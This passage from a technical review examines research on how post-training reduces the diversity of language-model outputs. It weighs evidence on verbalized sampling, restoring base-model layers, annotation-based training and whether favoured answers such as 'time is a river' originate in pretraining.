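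Researchers still disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) accepts typicality bias as a root cause and cites Liu's finding that SFT preserves diversity while DPO reduces it. That finding would fit the typicality-bias hypothesis better than Zhang and colleagues' own figures do. But Liu's main measure often counted rewording as variety, so SFT may have narrowed the range of meanings in the answers without affecting the score.

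### Where the favourite answer comes from

Raising probabilities to the power γ changes their sizes but not their order, so among equally good answers, the one that dominates after training is the one the base model already gave most often. On this account, post-training concentrates the output on an answer that pretraining had already made the most likely. A critic could then accept that post-training narrowed the model and still point out that it narrowed towards whatever was most common in the pretraining text.

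Some results fit this description. In West and Potts's test, 7 was the most frequent number for both the base and chat models, and most of GX-Chen and colleagues' collapsed runs settled on the number the starting model preferred.

The formula simplifies by using the same model to measure typicality and as the starting point for preference training. Zhang and colleagues' test measures typicality as likelihood under a base model, but preference training usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. With two separate models, the optimum for equally good answers is proportional to π_SFT × π_base^(α/β). Suppose SFT had reversed the shares of the four jokes, to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. With α/β at 5.7, joke A would still be the most likely, at 69%. With the much smaller value for 20-token jokes, joke D, the most likely after SFT, would remain so at 34%.

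Names in fiction may be an example of this. Zhang and colleagues print three stories that a chat model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye", and in all three a woman named Elara vanishes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* lists Elara as a characteristic name for Google's Gemma models and Elias for others. Elara is rare in human writing, so a base model seems unlikely to have favoured it. SFT on stories written by other models is a more plausible source.

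Zhang and colleagues' example of naming a US state is also hard to reconcile with a simple sharpening of the source text. When prompted directly, a model answered "California" 95% of the time and "Texas" most of the rest of the time. But in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text, New York was the most frequent state name and California came second. This is weak evidence, because "New York" is also a city, and a base model asked to name a state may well prefer California.

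The base model's most probable answer also may not be what most people say. In the earlier example of speakers asked for their names, "I don't know" was the most probable reply, although only 1% of them gave it. If raters liked all the replies equally, sharpening at γ = 1.3 would only double its share of the model's replies, to 2%, but sharpening at γ = 4 would raise it to 91%.

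## Recovering variety by verbalized sampling and other methods

When post-training concentrates a model's output on a few answers, the other answers may still be available at low probability. The reply to the critics covers the chat models people use only if this is true. Researchers have tried to recover these answers by changing the sampling settings, rewording requests and reusing the base model's weights.

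### Why sampling settings recover little

In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city, and it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". Raising the temperature helps little because, as in the earlier examples, much of the extra probability goes to invalid tokens. Across 14 models, they also found that valid tokens don't reliably rank above invalid ones among the less likely options, so a cut-off such as top-p that removes invalid tokens also removes valid ones.

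These losses compound over a long text. Suppose keeping a story coherent means losing 20% of the valid continuations at each point where the plot could branch. Only about 11% of the possible stories remain after ten such points, and about 1% after twenty.

The same study also contains evidence that the model still has the missing answers after post-training. The researchers had the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B name a random US state, and calculated what would happen if the software were given the number of valid tokens at each step and kept exactly that many of the most likely ones. With a suitable temperature, the model would then name all the states equally often and make no errors. It had therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, even though it gave most of the valid ones very little probability.

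The ranking was less reliable in open-ended writing, where Banayeeanzade and colleagues used another model to label tokens as valid or invalid and allowed only valid ones for the first two steps. The average embedding distance between the resulting texts was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off, although scores varied widely. This method shows that more variety exists, but users can't reach it this way because everyday software has no such labels.

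### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling is meant to recover that variety through prompting. In the version Zhang and colleagues recommend, standing instructions tell the model to answer every query with five possible responses, each with a numerical probability. The model should sample them at random from either the full distribution or its tails, defined here as responses with a probability below 0.10. The user then makes an ordinary request, such as for a short story about a bear.

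In the paper's examples, direct prompting (asking for one answer at a time) produced three stories that all open with "The old bear ambled through". With verbalized sampling, one bear was a tax accountant in Seattle, another came down from the constellation Ursa Major, and a third woke from hibernation to find the forest turned to glass.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that different kinds of request have different modes, or most likely replies. They assume that a collapsed model always gives the mode. When asked for one joke, it gives one joke. When asked for several, it gives a list, and when asked for jokes with probabilities, it gives a list with numbers attached. The base model tells the four coffee jokes from the previous section 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The table shows what happens if someone picks one of these jokes from the collapsed model's reply.

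| Request | Reply, the same every time | Chance of picking A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| One joke | A | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Four jokes | A, B, C, D | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Four jokes with probabilities | A (40%), B (30%), C (20%), D (10%) | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% |

A plain list of jokes doesn't show which are more common, so "Verbalized Sampling" assumes each is equally likely to be picked. If the model also states each joke's probability, someone can pick jokes in the right proportions. "Verbalized Sampling" also proves that if every stated probability is within a certain margin of the base model's, each joke's chance of being picked is within that margin too.

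This proof shows that a list with probabilities could reproduce the base model's distribution, but not that any model's list does. It assumes that the model can list every possible answer and give each one its correct probability, which is conceivable for the 50 US states but not for jokes.

The argument also implies that stated probabilities should make the output more faithful to the base model but slightly less diverse. For the same four jokes, the plain list has an effective number of 4 because it weights them evenly, while the list with stated probabilities has 3.33. Yet Zhang and colleagues report higher diversity for verbalized sampling. Their diversity scores count every item in a reply equally, whatever its stated probability, so if asking for probabilities helps with poems and jokes, it must do so by changing which ones the model writes, which the proof doesn't cover.

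### Poems, stories and jokes

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 responses per prompt. The model wrote five responses per reply with both verbalized sampling and list prompting, which asks for several answers in one reply without probabilities. The scores are average embedding distances, in percent, averaged over models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

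| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Asking for another answer at each turn | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| List prompting | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized sampling with step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

In the main result, verbalized sampling makes output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting does, but asking for a plain list provides much of that gain. For poems, list prompting adds 6.9 points to the diversity score and verbalized sampling adds 10.5, so the list accounts for 66% of the improvement, compared with 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. Verbalized sampling with step-by-step reasoning scores highest, but the comparison includes no list prompt with the same reasoning, so it can't show how much of the extra gain comes from asking for probabilities.

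The probabilities make a larger difference in human ratings. For each kind of writing, 30 people rated 90 pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| List prompting | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Verbalized sampling | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

By these ratings, asking for a plain list produces 93% of the gain for jokes but only 35% for poems and 6% for stories. This is the best evidence that verbalized sampling does more than ask for a list, although it covers only ten topics per kind of writing, and the raters agreed only moderately about poems. The recommended prompt also tells the model to sample at random, so some of the advantage may come from that instruction rather than from asking for probabilities. Testing a list prompt with the same instruction would separate the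 two effects.

Verbalized sampling increased variety but lowered quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Quality fell by 4.3 points in two smaller models and by 2.7 points in two larger ones, compared with 2.2 and 1.1 points for plain lists. Adding step-by-step reasoning removed nearly all of the loss from verbalized sampling in the smaller models and turned it into a small gain in the larger ones. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smaller models handle the more complicated request less well.

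A test with mathematics problems suggests that the added variety is useful. Two models wrote 1,000 competition questions with each method, and three small Qwen models were then fine-tuned on them. The small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics benchmarks before this training, 30.6% after training on questions from direct prompting, 34.3% with list prompting, and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. If the extra variety had been mostly error, it probably wouldn't have helped. Here too, list prompting provided about two thirds of verbalized sampling's gain over direct prompting.

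### How much of the base model's variety returns

Unlike these comparisons, the test on the 70B Tulu 3 models includes a base model. It produced the 66.8% figure that supporters of the reply can cite. With direct prompting, the score for poems fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 at every stage of post-training.

After DPO, verbalized sampling reached 66.8% of the base model's score, while direct prompting reached 23.8%. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered about 19.5 of the 34.6 points lost between the base model and the DPO model, or 56% of the loss.

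The loss of variety at DPO looks mostly reversible, because verbalized sampling scored about the same before and after DPO. The loss at SFT looks more lasting, because even with verbalized sampling the SFT model scored about 15 points below the base model. These results fit the idea that preference training mainly changes which answer a model gives when asked for just one, while SFT also narrows the set of answers it can easily produce. But they cover only one model family and one kind of writing, which is too little to establish that.

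The base model's score is also a questionable target, because some of its poems were probably failures, which increase the distance between responses. If so, verbalized sampling may have recovered more than 56% of the worthwhile variety. The comparison could also overstate the benefit of verbalized sampling, because the base model generated each poem separately, while the post-trained model generated several in one reply, with the earlier ones in its context.

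### Coverage and independent samples

A model that writes five jokes in one reply can avoid repeating itself. This makes lists useful to someone who wants options, but the items are not independent samples. In West and Potts's test, post-trained models also avoided repeats when they wrote ten random numbers in a row.

A diversity score that compares individual jokes can be high even when a model repeats itself completely. Suppose a model gives the same list of five jokes every time. Six replies contain 30 jokes, which form 435 pairs, and 75 of those pairs match while 360 don't. If identical jokes have a distance of 0 and different jokes have a distance of 1, the average distance is 0.83, though the last five replies added nothing new. Each user would see variety within the list, but everyone would see the same five jokes, so the score would offer little reassurance to critics who worry that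 millions of users get the same ideas.

Zhang and colleagues measured coverage with 40 questions that have many correct answers, such as "Name a US state". They collected 100 answers to each question, with 20 per reply for the list methods, and calculated the share of correct answers that appeared at least once. They also calculated the KL divergence between the frequencies of a model's answers and those of the same answers in the RedPajama pretraining text, which is zero when the two match.

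| Method | Coverage | KL divergence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 10% | 14.43 | 100% |
| List prompting | 64% | 4.27 | 96% |
| Verbalized sampling | 67% | 3.50 | 96% |

Plain lists provide about 95% of the gain in coverage and 93% of the fall in divergence. Neither method could match a very uneven distribution, because the researchers collected answers 20 to a reply. If a reply contains no repeats, each answer can appear in it only once, or at most five times in 100 answers. A name that made up 15% of the mentions in the source text could therefore make up at most 5% of the answers.

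Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested plain lists on a larger scale. They took requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 18 open models. Their score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the total for 50 distinct answers of the highest quality, so repeats add nothing and poor answers add little. They compared three ways of asking.

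| Request | Best single model | Model chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| All possible answers | 23.8% | 18.1% |

The prompt that worked best asked for all the answers and didn't mention probabilities. But as the lists grew longer, quality fell and became less consistent, and asking for a single answer produced better answers on average. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did best with the longest lists. Its answers were unusually varied but not especially good, so a model can score well through quantity even when the score includes quality.

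One way to avoid dependence is to take a single item from each list. Zhang and colleagues did this in simulated conversations where one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and the model under test played the other person. At each turn, the model under test offered several replies and the software picked one.

Verbalized sampling produced simulated donations whose distribution was closer to that of 200 real conversations than direct prompting did. With this method, GPT-4.1 matched the real distribution about as well as a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on 739 other real conversations. The simulated people also resisted and changed their minds more realistically, though their language remained more complex than real participants' language.

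This is better evidence of recovered variety than a diverse list, because each conversation was separate. It is weaker evidence that the probabilities matter, because in one of the two settings the researchers adopted, the software ignored the stated numbers and picked a reply at random. They compared verbalized sampling only with direct prompting here, so plain lists might have done equally well.

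### What the stated probabilities describe

The strongest evidence for the stated probabilities comes from US states. Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated for the 50 states over ten replies, and found a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the frequencies in RedPajama. They take this as a sign that the model retains the distribution it learned in pretraining. The 0.12 isn't comparable with the 3.50 above, which is based on the frequencies of actual answers and averaged over 40 questions and many models.

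When asked directly to name one state, the chat model answered "California" 95% of the time, so the stated probabilities don't describe how it responds to that request. They may instead reflect knowledge about the world. A model that has learned which states people mention most often could write down suitable numbers, just as it could estimate each state's population. That wouldn't mean it could draw on an equally broad distribution when writing a story.

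For open-ended requests, the probabilities a model states are hard to take literally. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the probabilities of five coffee jokes add up to 0.47, which would mean that these five make up nearly half of all the jokes the model could tell about coffee.

Such numbers also vary between models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely a described traveller would be to choose each of 300 US airports. When they repeated a request to the same model, the top-ranked destinations soon became stable. But Llama models of different sizes gave very different distributions, and two sizes had the same top five airports in fewer than 13% of comparisons. Model size affected the distributions more than the traveller's description did.

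If stated probabilities directly reflected what models learned in pretraining, models from one family should agree more closely, assuming they learned from similar text. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the stated probabilities match the models' actual choices of destination. They cite Hu and Levy's argument that reading a model's probabilities directly is more faithful than asking the model about them. For most uses of verbalized sampling, the stated probabilities are therefore best treated as part of the wording that draws out more varied answers.

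### Restoring layers from the base model

Anyone with both sets of weights can combine a chat model with its base model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replaced a block of neighbouring layers in a post-trained model with the corresponding layers from its base model. This requires no further training, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run.

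The layers were chosen with a test in which each candidate model produced a random digit or letter from a stated range, such as a whole number from 0 to 5. The test measured how much probability the model gave to valid characters and how evenly it spread that probability among them. The chosen block of layers gave the most even spread while keeping at least 90% of the post-trained model's validity score. This meant restoring 6 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Qwen2.5 7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B.

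On poems, stories and jokes, the restored models' outputs were on average 42.5% more diverse by embedding distance, and their judged quality was 2.1% lower. The average is less certain because the reported Qwen scores for poems and stories are identical, which may be a copying error. The increase in diversity is clearer on the 40 questions with many correct answers. For example, when asked to name a US national park, the post-trained Llama model gave Yellowstone in all eight printed answers, while the restored model named eight different parks.

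They also tested verbalized sampling on these questions, alone and with restored layers. The table gives the share of correct answers that appeared at least once in 128 attempts.

| Model | Post-trained | With verbalized sampling | With restored layers | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 37% | 46% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 25% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 19% | 31% | 36% |

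Restoring layers worked better than verbalized sampling for Llama and Gemma, and slightly worse for Qwen. Combining the two methods worked best for all three models, so verbalized sampling alone had not recovered all the available variety. With both methods, Llama's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 92.4%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 also helped the unmodified Llama model, bringing its coverage to 33%, but it helped Qwen and Gemma less. Raising the temperature seems to help more with short factual answers like these than with long texts.

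Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the model hardly changed coverage, and restoring the last layers instead reduced Qwen's accuracy to 69.5%. Some of the narrowing therefore seems to depend on particular layers, and a model can lose much of it and still follow instructions.

Given 64 attempts at each school mathematics problem, the restored Gemma model solved 84% of the problems at least once, and the post-trained model solved 26%. These figures exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers had selected problems that the post-trained model failed when it always chose the most likely token. Almost any change to the model would be likely to help on such problems.

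This method shows less than verbalized sampling about what survives post-training, because the added variety may come from the base weights the researchers put back. They also did not test the base models, so their results can't show what share of the original variety returned.

### Writing with both models at once

Wang and colleagues keep the base and post-trained models separate and switch between them while generating text. Their method uses the base model where several continuations are plausible and the post-trained model elsewhere. It relies on earlier findings that a base model and its post-trained version make similar predictions for most tokens.

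In one version, the base model writes the next token if its most likely candidate has a probability below a threshold, and otherwise the post-trained model writes it. Suppose the text so far is "This summer you should visit". The base model may give no destination more than 8%, so it writes the next token, which might be "Grand". If it then gives "Canyon" a probability of 97%, the post-trained model takes over. Other versions always leave punctuation or small grammatical words to the post-trained model. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text, which increases variety and usually lowers quality.

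The researchers tested this on instructions, dialogue and creative writing with pairs of Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B models. They used 11 measures of diversity and two of quality, and compared each method's full range of trade-offs between the two. Their best version improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest alternative, and human evaluations supported the result. The listed alternatives included having one model write several answers in sequence, which resembles list prompting, but not verbalized sampling.

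This result bears more on whether the base model's variety is worth having than on whether it survives post-training. If that variety were mostly error, giving the base model control at the points where texts diverge should have damaged quality more. The method needs the base model at every step, so it can't help people who use closed commercial models, whose base weights are not public.

### Training that keeps the variety

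Developers could also prevent the loss. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* describes a method that begins in pretraining. The researchers placed short labels before passages of the pretraining text to give details such as the topic, location and people involved. The model learned to predict the labels as well as the text, and so learned a wide range of possible subjects.

During SFT, each example answer came with labels, which the researchers excluded from the loss. The model therefore learned to write an answer that fits given labels, without learning to prefer the labels common in the SFT data. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes its own labels, such as "Baghdad" for the location, and then writes a story that fits them.

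They measured variety by the entropy of eight story features, including setting, genre and the main character's name. Higher entropy means more variety.

| Model size | Base | Ordinary SFT | SFT with labels | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

At 2.5B, the model with labels scored within about a point of the ordinary SFT model on general knowledge and school mathematics. A model can evidently learn to follow instructions without losing most of its variety. But the labels have to be there from the start. Adding them only during SFT gave the 1B model a score of 7.06, much closer to ordinary SFT.

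Another experiment helps answer a question the Olmo 3 models left open: how much the training data itself causes the narrowing. The researchers trained 2.5B models on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in a model's stories rose and fell with the variety in its data. With labels, the variety of topics depended much less on the data. This is cleaner evidence for the role of data than the comparison between Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models, because the researchers changed the range of topics while keeping the training method and the amount of data the same.

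These models are tiny by current standards and had no preference training. DPO or RLHF might still narrow the choice of labels and bring the problem back.

### Whether prompting is enough

Karouzos and colleagues, who studied the Olmo 3 models, say that methods applied after training are not enough to solve the problem. If they mean that such methods don't restore the base model's full variety, most of the evidence supports them. Verbalized sampling left the Tulu 3 model with much less variety than its base model, and restoring layers added variety that verbalized sampling had not recovered.

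*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* provides broader evidence from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. To increase variety, the researchers had the post-trained models either brainstorm ideas before writing a story or write several stories in one conversation, with an instruction to make them different. Writing several stories together helped more, but neither method closed the gap with the base models, a gap that grew with model size.

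That can be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more from verbalized sampling, because a larger model may gain more from a better prompt and still end up further below its base model. The models in these experiments were also not asked for probabilities, so the results are more direct evidence against list prompting than against verbalized sampling.

The view is too strong if it means that post-training erased the variety. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any sensible answers it draws out must already have been available in the post-trained model. Verbalized sampling, and even asking for a plain list, draws out many such answers. In the experiment with US states, the valid options were ranked correctly but given too little probability. The fourth premise of the reply therefore holds in part, since users can recover a substantial share of a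 chat model's lost variety by asking differently, but probably not all of it.

Nobody can yet give that share precisely. To measure it, researchers would have to discard the failed answers from both the base model and the prompted chat model, then count the different answers that remain. They would also need to repeat the test on newer models, because both the size of the loss and the response to such prompts may have changed since Zhang and colleagues published their results in 2025.

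## Convergence already present in base models

Prompting can elicit answers that a chat model seldom gives, and many of those answers probably come from pretraining. The answers the model gives most often may come from pretraining too. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that a model learns these common answers during pretraining, and that post-training only reveals or magnifies them. Peter West also co-wrote the West and Potts study, which supplies much of the evidence that base models are more varied.

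### Similarity after each stage of post-training

Fortier and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers to each request from two Olmo 3 and two Tulu 3 models after every stage of post-training, then averaged the similarity between the answers' embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
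| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The paper concludes that answers are already very similar after SFT and that later stages make them only slightly more similar. The requests with the most uniform answers were also nearly the same after SFT, DPO and RLVR, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

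It is doubtful that a similarity of 0.71 means answers are very alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the same embedding model to compare other models' answers to up to 50 of these requests. They paired answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, because the answers still share a subject, length and tone. By that standard, the Tulu models' answers after SFT are about as similar as answers with different ideas, and most of their convergence comes with DPO. Only the Olmo models are clearly above that level after SFT. The comparison is rough because the level varies between requests.

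Fortier and colleagues also left the base models out of this experiment because base models don't reliably answer such requests. So the results can't show that any convergence came before SFT.

### Thirty examples of a format

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves, using 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of instructions paired with good answers, and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of the LIMA examples involved writing a metaphor. None of the 30 metaphors covered the topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons that the model later favoured, such as a river for time.

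Fortier and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model for 100 metaphors on each topic. The model most often described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map, while its metaphors for hope varied more. The 30 examples had taught the model a sentence pattern but not these answers, so the researchers infer that the answers came from pretraining.

In further runs, they added one more metaphor for each topic, paired with the exact instruction they would use in the test. In some runs this was the model's existing favourite, and in others it was a food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich or nostalgia as a cupcake from a bakery that had closed. In the main runs they trained a small set of added weights, and in a repeat they trained all the model's weights. The table shows how often the favourite appeared in the repeat.

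| Topic and favourite | Format examples only | Favourite added once | Food metaphor added once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

One extra example usually made the favourite comparison much more common, but the food comparisons never appeared in the output. Adding an example of a comparison the model rarely made had a weak effect. In the main runs, adding a topic's sixth most common comparison brought its share to between 1% and 12%.

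Fortier and colleagues go too far in saying that SFT data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data, and seven copies were still less than 1% of the examples. They consider even one copy a generous test, since models converge on many answers that never appear in post-training data, but a developer's data could easily contain a phrase seven times.

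The last column of the table is evidence against their suggestion that more diverse instruction data might not reduce sameness. Although the model never used the food comparisons, the metaphors it had used most became less common on every topic. With 100 metaphors per topic, a drop of 4 points could be chance, but the drop from 79% to 32% for nostalgia is far too large.

Two details of the method may have added to the convergence. Claude, Anthropic's chat model, wrote the 30 metaphors, which may have passed on some of a post-trained model's preferences along with the format. Sampling with a top-p of 0.9 also raised the favourite's average share in the main runs to 39%, from 30% with no cut-off, though the favourites stayed the same.

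### Base models with an assistant's opening

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models without fine-tuning, using three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which the model had to complete. The second kind listed three well-known metaphors first, including love as a battlefield. The third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt.

Llama 3.1 compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm when given the plain prompt, but mostly to rivers and thieves when given either of the other prompts. The table gives each base model's most common comparison after "Sure! Happy to help."

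| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Four polite words led the Llama base model to compare time to a river in 87% of its answers, more than the 57% it reached after fine-tuning on the format examples.

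Time is an extreme case, however. Schaeffer and colleagues tested twelve topics on newer chat models and found that each model's answers varied least when they were about time. In nine of the table's fifteen cells, the favourite accounts for less than 40% of the answers. Some of the weaker favourites are closely related, such as the light, the candle and the lighthouse for hope, so the table may understate how similar the ideas are.

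### Whether the favourites come from pretraining

These results show that base models produce some outputs more often than others. They are weaker evidence that pretraining causes the sameness of chat models' outputs, because the base models' most common outputs depend so much on the prompt.

The plain prompt is the closest to ordinary base-model use, and it produced varied answers, as expected if the reply to the critics is right. Some of that variety was only in form. Many completions didn't follow the "[topic] is a [something]" pattern, so the software that extracted the comparisons often missed them. But many also differed in meaning. One described nostalgia as "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother", a different idea from a time machine.

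The prompt with three examples has a more obvious problem, which is that the examples were clichés, so the most likely next line is another cliché. Fortier and colleagues checked this by changing the examples and counting the resulting metaphors for time.

| Examples in the prompt | River | Thief | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three common ones | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Three less common ones | 27% | 2% | 71% |
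| One common, one less common, one implausible | 64% | 15% | 21% |

With the less common examples in the prompt, the "other" answers included 26 different comparisons. The model could evidently produce a wide range, and its answers depended on the style of the prompt. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in conversations, with base models generally adapting to the style of the context more than post-trained models do. Still, the model answered with a river 27% of the time, even though none of the less common examples mentioned one.

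The objection about metaphors doesn't apply to "Sure! Happy to help.", which contains none. But Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 all date from 2024 or later, when the web already contained a lot of chatbot output. Developers may also deliberately include assistant-style text in pretraining. Fortier and colleagues suggest that exposure to such text could explain why Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge.

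A model trained on chatbot output would continue a helpful opening as a chatbot would. Its preference for rivers would then come from pretraining, but the rivers might be in the pretraining text because of the post-training of earlier chatbots. Testing a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would help separate these explanations, but Fortier and colleagues did not test one.

Some favourites also changed during post-training. After the Llama models were fine-tuned on the format examples, time was still a river and doubt a shadow, but language changed from a bridge to a map, nostalgia from a time machine to a photograph, and hope from light to a seed. Sharpening alone can't explain this, because it doesn't change which answer is most likely. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several possible favourites, and that different prompts or training data bring out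 different ones.

In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues could not predict the models' favourites from how often they occurred in the pretraining text. This counts against the critics' view that models simply repeat whatever is most common. However, a count over the whole pretraining text may be the wrong test, because a model predicts what follows a particular opening. Pages that announce a metaphor may be mostly school exercises, which would favour well-known examples. This explanation is a guess, and Fortier and colleagues do not commit to a mechanism.

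The evidence is also narrow. It covers five topics and one kind of writing, and all the fine-tuning used one small base model. Fortier and colleagues mention similar patterns in other tasks, such as naming a sorting algorithm, but studied only metaphors in detail.

### The number 7 and the first words of an answer

When asked for a random number, the base models West and Potts tested already favoured 7, though much less than the post-trained models, one of which gave it most of the time. People also tend to choose 7, so the base models may have learned this preference from human writing. West and Potts suggest that the bias may begin in the base model and that post-training makes it worse.

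Not every favourite number has this history, since the base model of the OpenAI model that favoured 97 spread its answers fairly evenly.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, examined how the narrowing develops within an answer. They used the branching factor, which is the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. For an answer of N tokens, it is

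B = exp(H/N),

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and one that always wrote the same text would have a branching factor of 1.

Base models typically had two to five times the branching factor of their post-trained versions. The gap was widest at the beginning of an answer, where the branching factor could be 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the post-trained one. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 effective openings and the post-trained model only two or three.

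Yang and colleagues propose that post-training mainly steers a model towards opening words such as "Sure", and that the base model already has a narrow range of continuations after such words. To test this, they had the Llama 3 70B base model write most of each answer. Whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability, a much smaller chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor fell to the low range typical of post-trained models.

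Some of this drop may result from the method. The chat model took over exactly where the base model had several options, so its words could have determined the answer's content as well as its tone. Fortier and colleagues' fixed opening avoids this problem, since it contained nothing about rivers and the base model wrote everything that followed.

Base models also narrow as they write, without help from a chat model. Their branching factor tends to fall over the course of an answer, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply and then fell again. Post-trained models mostly behaved the same way.

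This narrowing happens within a single text and doesn't by itself make separate answers alike. Once a story has a lighthouse keeper in it, the next few sentences become easier to predict, but another attempt may begin with a tax accountant. Post-training reduces the number of ways to begin, which makes separate answers more likely to develop in the same way. The branching factor doesn't measure how much this affects meaning, because it counts two openings as different even if they mean the same thing.

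### The relocation thesis

These findings support the claim that a model's favoured outputs originate in pretraining rather than post-training, and that the assistant setting makes some of them more likely. The assistant setting includes anything that leads a model to write as an assistant, such as SFT, preference training, a chat template or a helpful opening.

The thesis is compatible with the reply's first premise, because a base model can give some answers more often than others and still vary more than its chat version, if the chat version gives those answers even more often. The thesis limits the third premise, that post-training causes the loss of variety. Post-training could cause most of the narrowing without being the source of the answers that remain.

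In the weakest sense, however, pretraining supplies every possible answer. The thesis is informative only if "supplies" means that an answer is already fairly common in the base model's output under some ordinary prompt. The river for Llama 3.1 and the number 7 meet this standard, but the sandwich does not.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports the thesis with evidence about the assistant's character. The researchers identified a direction in the internal activity of post-trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models that corresponds to the assistant, then pushed the base models' activity in that direction. The base models then tended to write as helpful kinds of people, and mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often. The researchers conclude that the assistant's character comes mainly from helpful human characters already in the base model, and that post-training adds other traits, such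 as being an AI.

Lake and colleagues see a chat model's answer as a combination of several base-model answers. They also say that a suitable prompt can get similar answers from the base model without further training.

As a counterexample, Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones was small or near zero in base models and emerged during post-training across several open model families. Post-training can therefore create preferences as well as reveal existing ones, so researchers need to test separately whether each favoured output was already present in the base model. The direct evidence so far covers a few metaphors and one number.

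### Similar answers from different companies' models

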